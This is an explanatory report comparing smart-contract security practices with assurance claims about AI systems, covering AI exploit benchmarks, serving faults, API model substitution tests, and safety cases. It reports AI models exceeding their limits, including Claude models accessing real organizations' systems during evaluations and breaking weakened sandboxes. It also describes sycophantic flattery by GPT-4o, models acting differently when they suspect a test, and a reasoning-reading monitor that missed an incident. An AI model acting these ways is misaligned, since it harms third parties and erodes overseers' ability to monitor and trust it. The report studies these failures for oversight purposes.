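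OpenZeppelin (2026) examined some of the most recent faults in EVMbench's answer key and concluded that at least four of those rated high severity were not real, because existing checks in the contracts prevent them. An agent that correctly ignored these would have lost points. Removing the four would raise the top score only from 47.5% (57 of 120) to 49% (57 of 116), but it could easily change the ranking, because second and fourth place were only three faults apart. OpenZeppelin checked only part of the set, so there may be more errors.

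Most of the organizations that publish these results have a commercial interest in them. Peng and colleagues, one of whom works at BlockSec, which sells audits, recommend that AI agents work alongside human auditors. OpenZeppelin is developing AI tools. Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026) reports that its own product found 67% of the faults, compared with 47% for Claude Opus. Nethermind ran the test itself on a public set of answers, though its product may well be better than a general-purpose model.

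InternetUA's *ШІ знайшов майже 5000 вразливостей у проєктах Bitcoin* (2026) gives some idea of the work that AI reviews create. It reports that a volunteer group called Bitcoin Red Team spent about 30 hours scanning 390 Bitcoin-related projects, mostly wallets, libraries and similar software rather than DeFi contracts. The group recorded 4,962 possible faults, about 91% of them from automated scanning, and rated 720 as high or critical. It confirmed about 21% by running code that reproduced the problem.

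The other 79% were not necessarily false, since the group may not have tried to reproduce all of them. The group had informed the owners of only 19 projects when it published these figures, and the organizer acknowledged that the number of reports could overwhelm developers. The scan took little more than a day, but checking and fixing the faults would take much longer. A team that pays for an AI review therefore also needs people who can judge the results.

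AI can also help auditors build better tools. Dahlgren (2026), in *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*, describes how Trail of Bits prepared to review Miden, a system for running programs with zero-knowledge proofs. Miden has its own programming language, which had almost no analysis tools. Over six months, AI agents built several, including a static analysis engine and a mathematical model of the system. The tools exposed a fault that could have let an attacker forge signatures and steal users' money. Work on the model also produced 95 software-checked proofs covering much of Miden's core library.

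This could let many more projects use formal verification, because writing the model and the proofs used to take a lot of expert time. A person still needs to check that the proven properties include what users care about, as at Balancer.

### AI systems as an aid to attackers

After finding a fault, as a review does, an attacker still has to turn it into money. In March 2026, Peng and colleagues gave five agents up to six hours to attempt each of the 22 recent thefts on a private copy of the blockchain. None of the 110 attempts made a profit. In the original EVMbench test, which used easier tasks, the best agent had succeeded in 72.2% of cases. Peng and colleagues concluded that the agents still could not exploit real protocols, even when they could find the fault.

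That conclusion was out of date within three months. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models on 12 contracts from SCONE-bench, a collection of contracts that real attackers had robbed. All 12 thefts came to light after the models' training data ended. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organizations, exploited all 12 in simulation.

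The two tests were not equally hard, because Cheng and colleagues counted a success if any of eight attempts worked, while Peng and colleagues allowed only one attempt. The tests also used different thefts and models. Still, the results show that the zero in March reflected the limits of particular models in a particular test. Cheng and colleagues, who work for or with the company that makes the model, expected models of similar ability to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. In June, Anthropic released such a model for general use, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model.

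An earlier version of SCONE-bench shows how quickly this changed. CyberInsider reports that in late 2025 the best available models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, reproduced 19 of 34 recent thefts (56%). The simulated proceeds were $4.6 million, compared with $35 million for Mythos Preview's 12 thefts.

The dollar figures are less useful than the success rates, although Anthropic presents being able to put a dollar value on an exploit as an advantage of testing on smart contracts. Truebit lost about $26 million in the real theft, so that one contract probably accounts for most of the $35 million. Cheng and colleagues calculate that simulated proceeds have been doubling every 0.7 months. But a trend measured in dollars can jump when a model exploits one more contract that holds a lot of money, and this trend would look quite different if the test had left out Truebit.

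Another of the 12 contracts belonged to Makina Finance. Mythos Preview was the only model in the test that could exploit it, and auditors had reviewed the code less than six months before the real theft. A model can therefore find a serious fault that a recent professional audit missed. The comparison favors the model, though, because every contract in the test was exploitable, while the auditors could not assume that about the code they reviewed. The test also did not measure how often the model would report faults in sound code.

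A working exploit largely solves the problem of false alarms, because the simulated theft either makes a profit or fails. Attackers benefit from this automatically. Developers can do the same by running AI reviewers on a private copy of their own contracts and prioritizing faults the reviewer can demonstrate. They should not discard the rest. In the test by Peng and colleagues, keeping only demonstrated faults would have thrown out every correct finding, and in 2021 Trail of Bits could not demonstrate the danger of Balancer's rounding.

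Searching for faults is also cheap. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions* reports on an experiment in which AI agents examined 2,849 new contracts and found two unknown faults. For GPT-5, computing cost about $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract, and the simulated proceeds were $3,694. An attacker would barely have made a profit at the time, but a developer could scan a contract for the same price and wouldn't need the search to make money.

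Whether attackers or defenders gain more from better models depends on when they search for bugs and whether anyone can still fix the code. A team can run the strongest available model before launch and correct what it finds. An attacker can search thousands of contracts after they launch and needs to succeed only once. Better models are therefore most dangerous to old contracts that nobody can change, such as Aztec Connect.

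### What each practice caught and missed

No study has compared all these practices on the same protocols, and none of the counts above measures formal verification. The evidence for proofs consists of individual cases, most of them published by Certora. Zhou and colleagues found that 87 of the victims in their data could pause their protocol in an emergency, but only 51 did so within two days, and one within the first hour.

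The table therefore lists documented examples, not success rates. The results for automatic tools and AI reviewers come from tests that researchers ran after the thefts. Comparing Nomad's reviewed code with its live code also exposed the problem only after the theft.

| Practice | What it caught | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | The first shift fault at Cetus; Balancer's rounding problem, though without a severity rating | The rewritten guard at Cetus; Euler's donation function; the fault at Makina |
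| Comparing reviewed and live code | The large share of unaudited code at Nomad | Vyper's compiler fault; Veil Cash's faulty key |
| Automatic tools that need no instructions | 11 of 127 attacks, all involving reentrancy (Chaliasos and colleagues) | 21 attacks that the tools had detectors for, and 95 that they did not |
| Tests and fuzzing | A storage conflict in an early Vyper release; rounding problems in early Balancer code | A Uniswap v4 fault that depended on the starting state |
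| Formal verification | Faults in Uniswap v4, Kamino and infiniFi, according to Certora | Balancer's rounding fault, because of weak properties and a simplified model |
| Review of settings and trusted parties | KelpDAO's reliance on LayerZero's verifier, though nobody acted on it | The same setting, in a later review of KelpDAO's token |
| Bug bounty | Serious faults at Aurora, Aztec Connect and Balancer | Euler's fault, despite a $1 million offer |
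| Monitoring and pausing | A flaw at Money On Chain; the second forged message at KelpDAO | The first forged message at KelpDAO; the thefts at Aztec Connect, which nobody could stop |
| AI review | 13 of 20 recent faults for the best agent (Peng and colleagues); all 12 in a later test (Cheng and colleagues) | Four of 22 recent faults that all eight agents missed in the earlier test |

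## Where deployed AI systems departed from what was stated

AI developers test a model before releasing it and publish some of the results. Customers then use the model through a website, an app or an API, which lets their own programs send it requests. The model's answers depend on its weights (the numbers produced by training), the software and chips that run it, and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator adds to each conversation. All of these can change after the tests. Customers usually see only the answers, whereas a DeFi user can look up the code at a contract's address.

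In April 2024 some users complained that Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. In a reply quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Jason Clinton of Anthropic said that tens of thousands of identical servers were loading the same unchanging file and running the same software. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," he wrote. This guarantee is fairly specific, because it covers an artifact (the model file) and a property (that it never changes). But users care about the answers, and the same file can produce worse answers if something else in the system goes wrong, as happened with later Claude models in 2025.

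### Faults in the servers that run Claude

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, each of which needs different software. The company says it holds all of these versions to "strict equivalence standards", so that users get the same quality of response whichever chip handles their request. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults that lowered response quality for some users in August and early September 2025.

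The first began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer texts. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some conversations went badly throughout. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misdirected message.

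The second fault was a wrong setting on the servers with Google chips. It occasionally made Claude choose tokens (words or pieces of words) that should almost never appear, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer.

The third fault was in a compiler. Claude writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token and then picking one of the most likely. To save time, the servers with Google chips used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. The method was supposed to make mistakes only among the less likely ones, but the compiler fault sometimes made it drop the most likely token. Anthropic's engineers had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024. They removed it in late August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, and this exposed the compiler fault the workaround had been hiding.

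Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations missed the decline that users reported. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final answer can miss it. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic corrected the first fault on 4 September, 30 days after it began. It credits users' detailed reports with helping to find the faults.

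Claude's compiler fault closely resembles Vyper's, since in both cases a repair left users exposed to a compiler error that tests had missed. Claude's was harder to find because it appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were running, while anyone could reproduce Vyper's every time by compiling two functions. The misdirected requests are only loosely like a proxy that points to the wrong logic contract, because a proxy gives every user the same code.

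Anthropic now runs quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, which is comparable to testing Nomad's bridge with its live settings. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the programmer Mike Hearn noticed the published test for the compiler fault only printed its results instead of checking them. Hearn thought Anthropic was relying too much on broad evaluations and too little on unit tests. The Vyper case supports that view, although unit tests are less dependable for intermittent faults.

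In spring 2026 Claude Code got worse again, this time without any change to the model or the API. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the tool. On 4 March, Anthropic deliberately lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude did before answering, and told users about the change. On 16 April, after several weeks of testing, it added an instruction to keep answers short. Broader tests later showed that the instruction lowered one score by 3%, and Anthropic removed it after four days.

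The remaining change, on 26 March, contained a bug. If a user left a session idle for more than an hour, the tool was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, but it did so at every later step. Claude therefore kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed code reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. But many staff were not using the public version of the tool, and an unrelated change hid the bug in most sessions even when they tested that version. Users' reports again led the company to the cause.

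This resembles an audit of the wrong commit, because many staff were testing something other than what customers had. It also resembles Euler's upgrade, in which reviewers read the changed lines without the older code that made them dangerous. When Anthropic later ran its AI code reviewer on the faulty change, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug once it could also read the related code, but Claude Opus 4.6 still missed it.

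### Testing which model an API serves

Any company can run an "open-weight" model, one whose developer has published its weights, and sell access to it. A provider can save money by storing the weights less precisely (quantization) or by substituting a cheaper model. To find out whether this was happening, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined 31 endpoints (connection points for particular models) at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models.

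They sent the same prompts to each endpoint and to their own copies of Meta's weights. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a simple comparison would show differences even between identical models. Gao and colleagues instead counted how many characters two answers had in common at the same positions. If a and b are the average numbers of matches within each set of answers, and c is the average between the two sets, the distance between them is

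a + b − 2c.

Suppose two answers from the same source match in 12 places on average, but answers from different sources match in 10. The distance is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 10) = 4. For identical sources it would be zero, apart from chance variation.

By this test, 11 of the 31 endpoints differed from Meta's weights. One differed about as much as Llama did from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Only two of the nine providers disclosed changes that could affect the answers. Liang co-founded one of the nine, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says Together did not see the results before publication. Other researchers can repeat the test with the published code for less than a dollar per prompt set.

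An endpoint can also change after a customer has tested it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) reports 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints at ten providers over more than four months. Every hour, the researchers sent each endpoint the letter "x", asked for one token, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages over consecutive sets of 24 queries.

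The endpoints of OpenAI and xAI, which sell their own models, showed one suspected change in 9.7 endpoint-years of monitoring. The other eight providers' endpoints showed 36 in 33.1 endpoint-years, about ten times the rate, though a single change in the first group is too few for a precise comparison. The researchers emphasize that 34 of the 37 changes affected open-weight models, but this count is less informative than the rates because most of the endpoints probably served such models.

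No provider confirmed any of the changes. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The method cannot distinguish a change to the model from a change to the hardware alone. It also needs providers to return probabilities, and only 164 of the 710 working endpoints that the researchers tried on the marketplace OpenRouter did so. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the answers. Its developers ran it on 131 endpoints.

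Ordinary reliability figures do not reveal when the model behind an AI endpoint changes. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out that the endpoint can stay online and respond at its usual speed during such a change. They monitored one model at several providers and found that some providers kept its behavior much more stable than others.

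The risk seems greater with resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official services are unavailable. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers and tested 24 endpoints at three of the most popular. Eleven endpoints (46%) failed an identity check, and three more gave unusual results. On a set of medical questions, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84%, while the resellers' versions scored about 37%.

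Zhang and colleagues caution that a low score doesn't show which model produced it, and that even a match with another model's typical answers supports substitution without proving it. They also don't extend their results to the 14 services they didn't test. But a researcher who published the 37% as Gemini's score would have misled readers, whatever caused the low score. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reported silent substitutions among ten commercial services that resell access to many models, along with lost context in long conversations and charges that did not match published prices.

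Honest providers also alter a model's answers, for example by discouraging repetition or adding a default system prompt, which complicates the tests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, adjusted Gao and colleagues' method to tolerate such settings, then simulated providers that secretly used another model for 10% of requests. With 200 requests, the adjusted method caught essentially none of these providers.

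The company's own method measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model. It corrects for any shift that affects all the answers, since a provider's settings would cause one, and then counts the answers that still look unusual. In 13 of 16 combinations of model and test conditions, it caught a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time. But it never caught one particular substitute, an older release of the same model, when requests used ordinary settings, even with 400 requests.

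The method wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. But the researchers relied on the providers' own descriptions and a short test to classify 26 endpoints as honest, so they could not be certain that those endpoints were. The method also requires a copy of the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on Claude or GPT.

Testing whether an API serves the stated model, as these studies do, closely resembles checking whether a contract's bytecode matches its published source, but the evidence is much weaker. Recompiling a contract gives nearly conclusive proof of a match. Testing an API gives only a probability of a match, covers only the period of the test, and may miss a small substitution. Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider could also recognize the test requests and send only those to the right model. The KelpDAO thieves used a similar trick when their tampered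 servers gave correct data to LayerZero's monitoring tools.

In principle, a provider could attach to each answer a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced it. Chauvin and colleagues report that generating one such proof takes several minutes for a fairly small model, which is too slow for a service that answers in seconds.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, as well as flattering people, the new version endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*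 says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early view was that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, asked experts to try the model, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the current one. The automated tests generally had good results, and the users seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, and no prelaunch test measured sycophancy. Sycophancy may even have improved the A/B test results, since people often enjoy agreement and flattery.

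Some of the expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the favorable figures and released the update. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," it later wrote. By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release was complete, user feedback and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

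OpenAI's sycophantic update failed in a fairly similar way to Balancer. In both cases, the tests left out the property that mattered, and reviewers who noticed something wrong could not show how much harm it would do. The comparison with DeFi is weaker in two respects. Whether a loan has enough collateral is a yes-or-no question, but a test for sycophancy will always require judgment because nobody can say exactly how much agreement is too much. OpenAI could also withdraw its update within days, whereas nobody could repair Aztec Connect.

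OpenAI has promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when the figures look good. The second promise is probably more valuable, because nobody may have written a test for the next problem. But it depends on managers listening to testers who cannot support their concerns with numbers.

An operator can also change a model's behavior by editing its system prompt, without retraining. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with a modified prompt. The company blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update. If one employee could make such a change alone, the system closely resembled a protocol with a single administrative key.

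### Security tests with an open internet connection

Anthropic also tests how well its models can break into computer systems. To measure what a model can do, it turns off some of the released version's safeguards and gives the model a fictional target inside a closed environment. These tests are safe only if the environment is actually closed.

In four incidents in 2026, the instructions for cybersecurity evaluations told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had left the connection open, and Claude gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. An outside company, Irregular, had built the evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

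On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. Two days later Anthropic began searching its records for similar cases, and on 24 July it found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic had not noticed them before the search, and the two affected organizations it had reached by the end of the month had not detected anything either.

The search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a group that also had internet access. Anthropic found this group in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The group included an incident from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

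Checking the network connection before the first test would probably have exposed the error, and Anthropic lists this check among the precautions that could have prevented the incidents. It also says its auditing before release did not reveal that its models would behave so badly in this situation. Anthropic had never tested them on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

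Anthropic changed its mind about how far the models were to blame. In July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test setup was mainly at fault, not the models' values or judgment. This conclusion relied on the models' written reasoning, which often described their surroundings as simulated. In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that judged the behavior misaligned. It found that the models had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

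To reach the new judgment, Anthropic's researchers restarted the models from points partway through the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. With clearer signs that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but generally acted as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Of the other two models that Anthropic studied in depth, one stopped when it realized that the systems were real, though it continued in most reruns from the same point. The other understood that its target was real but assumed that it had permission, and it was much less likely to continue when the researchers added hints that it did not.

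In a later simulation of a similar situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The improvement is encouraging, but Anthropic is cautious about how well the result predicts behavior outside a simulation.

The open connection resembles the failures at KelpDAO and Nomad, because the system's safety depended on a fact about its surroundings that nobody had checked. The models' behavior has no close counterpart in DeFi, because a contract has no means of recognizing that its data look wrong. Claude received evidence that its instructions were false, but in several runs it found reasons to continue.

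That behavior could also defeat a safeguard. Anthropic tested several monitoring systems on records of the incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterward missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. This resembles the failure of LayerZero's verifier, although nobody had tampered with the monitor's data.

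Safeguards can also miss part of a company's work entirely. METR reported in October 2026 that some OpenAI training runs had no monitoring when outside testing began. This closely resembles a smart contract left outside an audit's scope, because even an excellent check gives no assurance about systems it does not cover.

### How far outsiders can check these accounts

Most of what is known about these incidents comes from the companies responsible. Nobody outside Anthropic can compare versions of its code, as BlockSec did for Nomad, to confirm that 16% of requests were misrouted or that a compiler was at fault.

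The companies' first accounts were sometimes more favorable than later ones. On 9 September 2025, the status notice *Model output quality* described two faults, listed both as resolved, and said misdirected requests had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 traffic. Eight days later, the post-mortem described three faults and a peak of 16%, and said repairs to the first fault would continue as late as 18 September. Anthropic made a much larger correction when it revised its judgment of the security tests. Publishing corrections that reflect badly on the company makes its accounts more credible, but anyone who read only the first version would have been misled.

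Some statements are very hard to check from outside. During the 2025 faults, Anthropic said it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The technical explanation makes this plausible, and no published evidence contradicts it. But Anthropic was not among the ten providers that Chauvin and colleagues monitored, and it does not publish Claude's weights for comparison.

The public also learns only about problems that somebody noticed and chose to disclose. Willison's blog post about the 2025 faults, *Anthropic*, quotes Anthropic as saying that it does not "typically share this level of technical detail about our infrastructure". The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that few developers have the resources to search hundreds of millions of transcripts. It also reports researchers' claims that OpenAI's agents had used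 at least ten websites that the company had not disclosed. A developer that reports no incidents may therefore have had none, not looked for them, or chosen not to disclose them.

Outsiders' own records can show that an AI product has changed, though seldom why. InfoQ (2026) reports that during the Claude Code problems, Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 actions by the tool and found that Claude had begun editing code sooner and with less research. Anthropic's account does not confirm every detail, but it describes similar symptoms. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which set out to compare OpenAI's statements about sycophancy with its actions, also had to rely on publicly reported information.

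AI companies could not publish all their records, as a blockchain does, because these include customers' private conversations. The practical alternative is to give independent investigators access. Anthropic's agreement with METR on the security incidents covers transcripts from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension.

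## Judging an assurance claim about an AI system

Agreements like METR's let a few investigators look inside a company, but most people who rely on an AI model have only its developer's published claims. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and rated the model's risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior as low. The rating appears in the model's system card, the developer's report on its tested capabilities, risks and safeguards. A reader can begin by filling in the six parts of the claim, as with a DeFi guarantee.

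### What the "low" rating covers

The rating concerns misalignment, in which a model acts on aims or habits that its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives the main argument for the rating, and the system card updates that argument for the new model.

| Part | What Anthropic's claim contains |
|---|---|
| Property | The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low |
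| Model version | Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026 |
| System boundary | The model, Anthropic's own use of it, customers' use of it, and the monitoring and access limits around it |
| Assumptions | The model has no strong hidden abilities, tests show how it behaves elsewhere, monitoring works, and Anthropic has thought of the main routes to harm |
| Method | A written argument that combines behavior tests, experience with earlier models, training experiments and judgment |
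| Date | August 2026, updated in November |

The rating covers only catastrophic harm, which is narrower than safety in general. Much of the argument is about safeguards inside Anthropic, because Anthropic considers catastrophic harm less likely from customers' use than from its own internal use. A business worried that Mythos 5.2 might delete its files will learn little from the rating, because that accident would be far from catastrophic.

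An AI system's version is harder to identify than a contract's. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products use the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations must apply for Mythos. A test of the underlying model alone therefore doesn't describe either product exactly. For example, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the slightly older Claude Opus 5.5, the tests of the model as an agent left out the additional safeguards in customers' versions. Such results probably make the product look worse than it is, but they provide no evidence that the safeguards work.

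The August report mainly analyzes Mythos 5 and a model identified only as "Model 2". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes the new card's section on alignment risk as a "delta", meaning that it covers what has changed since that report. Euler's auditors also reviewed changes, and they missed how new code interacted with old. Reviewing changes is riskier for a model, because further training can alter its behavior anywhere, so a reviewer can't rely on any part being unchanged.

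Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published on 9 June, rated the alignment risk "low" in its summary and "very low" in its detailed section. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June. By the release of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised the rating to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5 therefore received a more favorable rating than its better-behaved successors, even though it had the most worrying incident. This is understandable if the rating reflects how much Anthropic knows as well as how the model behaves, but readers can't use the ratings to rank the models.

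Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is low but calls ratings of this type "a function of vibes". In Mowshowitz's view, Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel whether the new model has crossed a threshold. On biological risk, Mowshowitz asks what score would have been high enough to trigger the next threshold. The same question applies to misalignment, since a rating that no test result could change would not be evidence of anything.

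### What the 3.1% result supports

One test result is much more specific. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a program away from other systems, and recorded how often its models used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5 in 39%.

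This supports the conclusion that Mythos 5.2 respects such boundaries far more often than Mythos 5 did, at least in scenarios like these. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is too small to mean much. Outside evidence also suggests that the high figure for Mythos 5 reflected a real problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave Mythos 5 a security exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%) the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. The two tests are too different to compare 21% with 39%, but Mythos 5 often ignored limits in both.

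Mythos 5.2's rate of crossing boundaries in ordinary work could easily be much lower than 3.1%, because Anthropic weakened the sandbox on purpose and most everyday tasks give a model no reason to leave one. The 3.1% also does not measure catastrophic harm, since using a file from outside a sandbox may do no damage.

The test result also does not show that the behavior is rare enough. If a company ran 100 tasks just like the test scenarios, and each independently had a 3.1% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.969¹⁰⁰, or about 96%. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what lies outside the sandbox and whether something else would stop the model.

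A further complication is that Mythos 5.2 often suspects that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version considered this possibility in 96% of cases in an alignment evaluation. The forum writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites the system card's finding that in 43% of Anthropic's automated audits, an AI judge found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped one of its choices. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. cheema credits Anthropic with measuring this but complains that it gives little or no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behavior.

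That omission matters a great deal for the 3.1%. As an invented example, suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of scenarios and crosses the boundary in 1% of those, but in 22% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 22% = 3.1%, yet the rate in real work, where the model suspects nothing, would be 22%. But if suspecting a test makes a model more reckless, 3.1% overstates the real rate. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident with two newer models, the models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

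Anthropic could narrow this down by publishing separate rates for scenarios in which the model did and did not suspect a test. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the less realistic scenarios probably arouse more suspicion and may differ in other ways.

### Where the comparison with smart contracts breaks down

The six parts work for an AI claim, but the evidence for them is weaker. Many properties that matter in a model, such as sycophancy, take judgment to assess, and nobody has a complete specification of how a model ought to behave. Some requirements are precise, such as a rule that the model may use only the credentials it receives, but a model could follow every such rule and still do harm that no rule covers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the difficulty of writing a specification without leaving a substantial gap between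 what it states and what its writers intended. Buterin defined smart contract theft in terms of a similar gap after The DAO was exploited.

A model's answers also vary, and it may behave well 99 times and badly on the hundredth. A guarantee about it therefore has to be a limit on its failure rate, and showing that the rate is low takes many tests. As a rule of thumb, n independent runs without a failure make it unlikely that the true failure rate is above 3/n. To support a rate below one in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

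Dalrymple and colleagues describe a driverless car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles in the same conditions. This is a little generous, because a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. They also note that conditions may change, for example if human drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them.

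Asking the model doesn't settle the matter either. When Anthropic's researchers questioned Mythos 5 about its incident, it admitted possible harm more readily when told no outside observer would see the answers. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. Customers also cannot look up which model they are using, so even if a model were tested perfectly, they would have to trust the developer to serve that model.

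AI developers have some large advantages over the makers of smart contracts. They can correct a model, restrict who uses it, monitor it in use and withdraw it, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update. Anthropic found that the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and that the filters for autonomous work in its programming tool would have blocked two of them. A developer can therefore reasonably claim that a system is safe even if its model sometimes misbehaves.

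That claim depends on the filters and on the people who respond to alarms, so it needs evidence that both work. It also fails for models whose developers publish the weights, because anybody can copy such a model and remove its safeguards. The developer cannot recall the copies, just as Aztec Labs could not repair its old contracts.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments that a developer of advanced AI could make: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it will behave well even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

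Anthropic's August report has the form of a safety case and uses the first three of these arguments. Its first claim, about inability, is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. The next three claims are about behavior. Anthropic expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, considers it very unlikely that a model has severe undiscovered misalignment affecting everything it does, and expects little harm from undiscovered misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. In two further claims, Anthropic argues that its controls would probably prevent a catastrophe if the model misbehaved. The remaining claims are that Anthropic has considered enough ways for things to go wrong, and that the risk of somebody deliberately building misalignment into a model is low.

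The rating depends heavily on pervasive, undetected misalignment being very unlikely, because Anthropic considers its controls only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had it. Anthropic offers four kinds of evidence that such misalignment is very unlikely: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behavior, an examination of how it trained these particular models, and tests of their alignment. It says the experiments and the examination of training show only that the problem is "somewhat unlikely".

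Several modest pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason. A model that recognized tests and behaved well in them could make the results of Anthropic's alignment tests misleading, and if earlier models had done the same, experience with them would be misleading too. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Two bridge verifiers that read from the same servers have a similar weakness.

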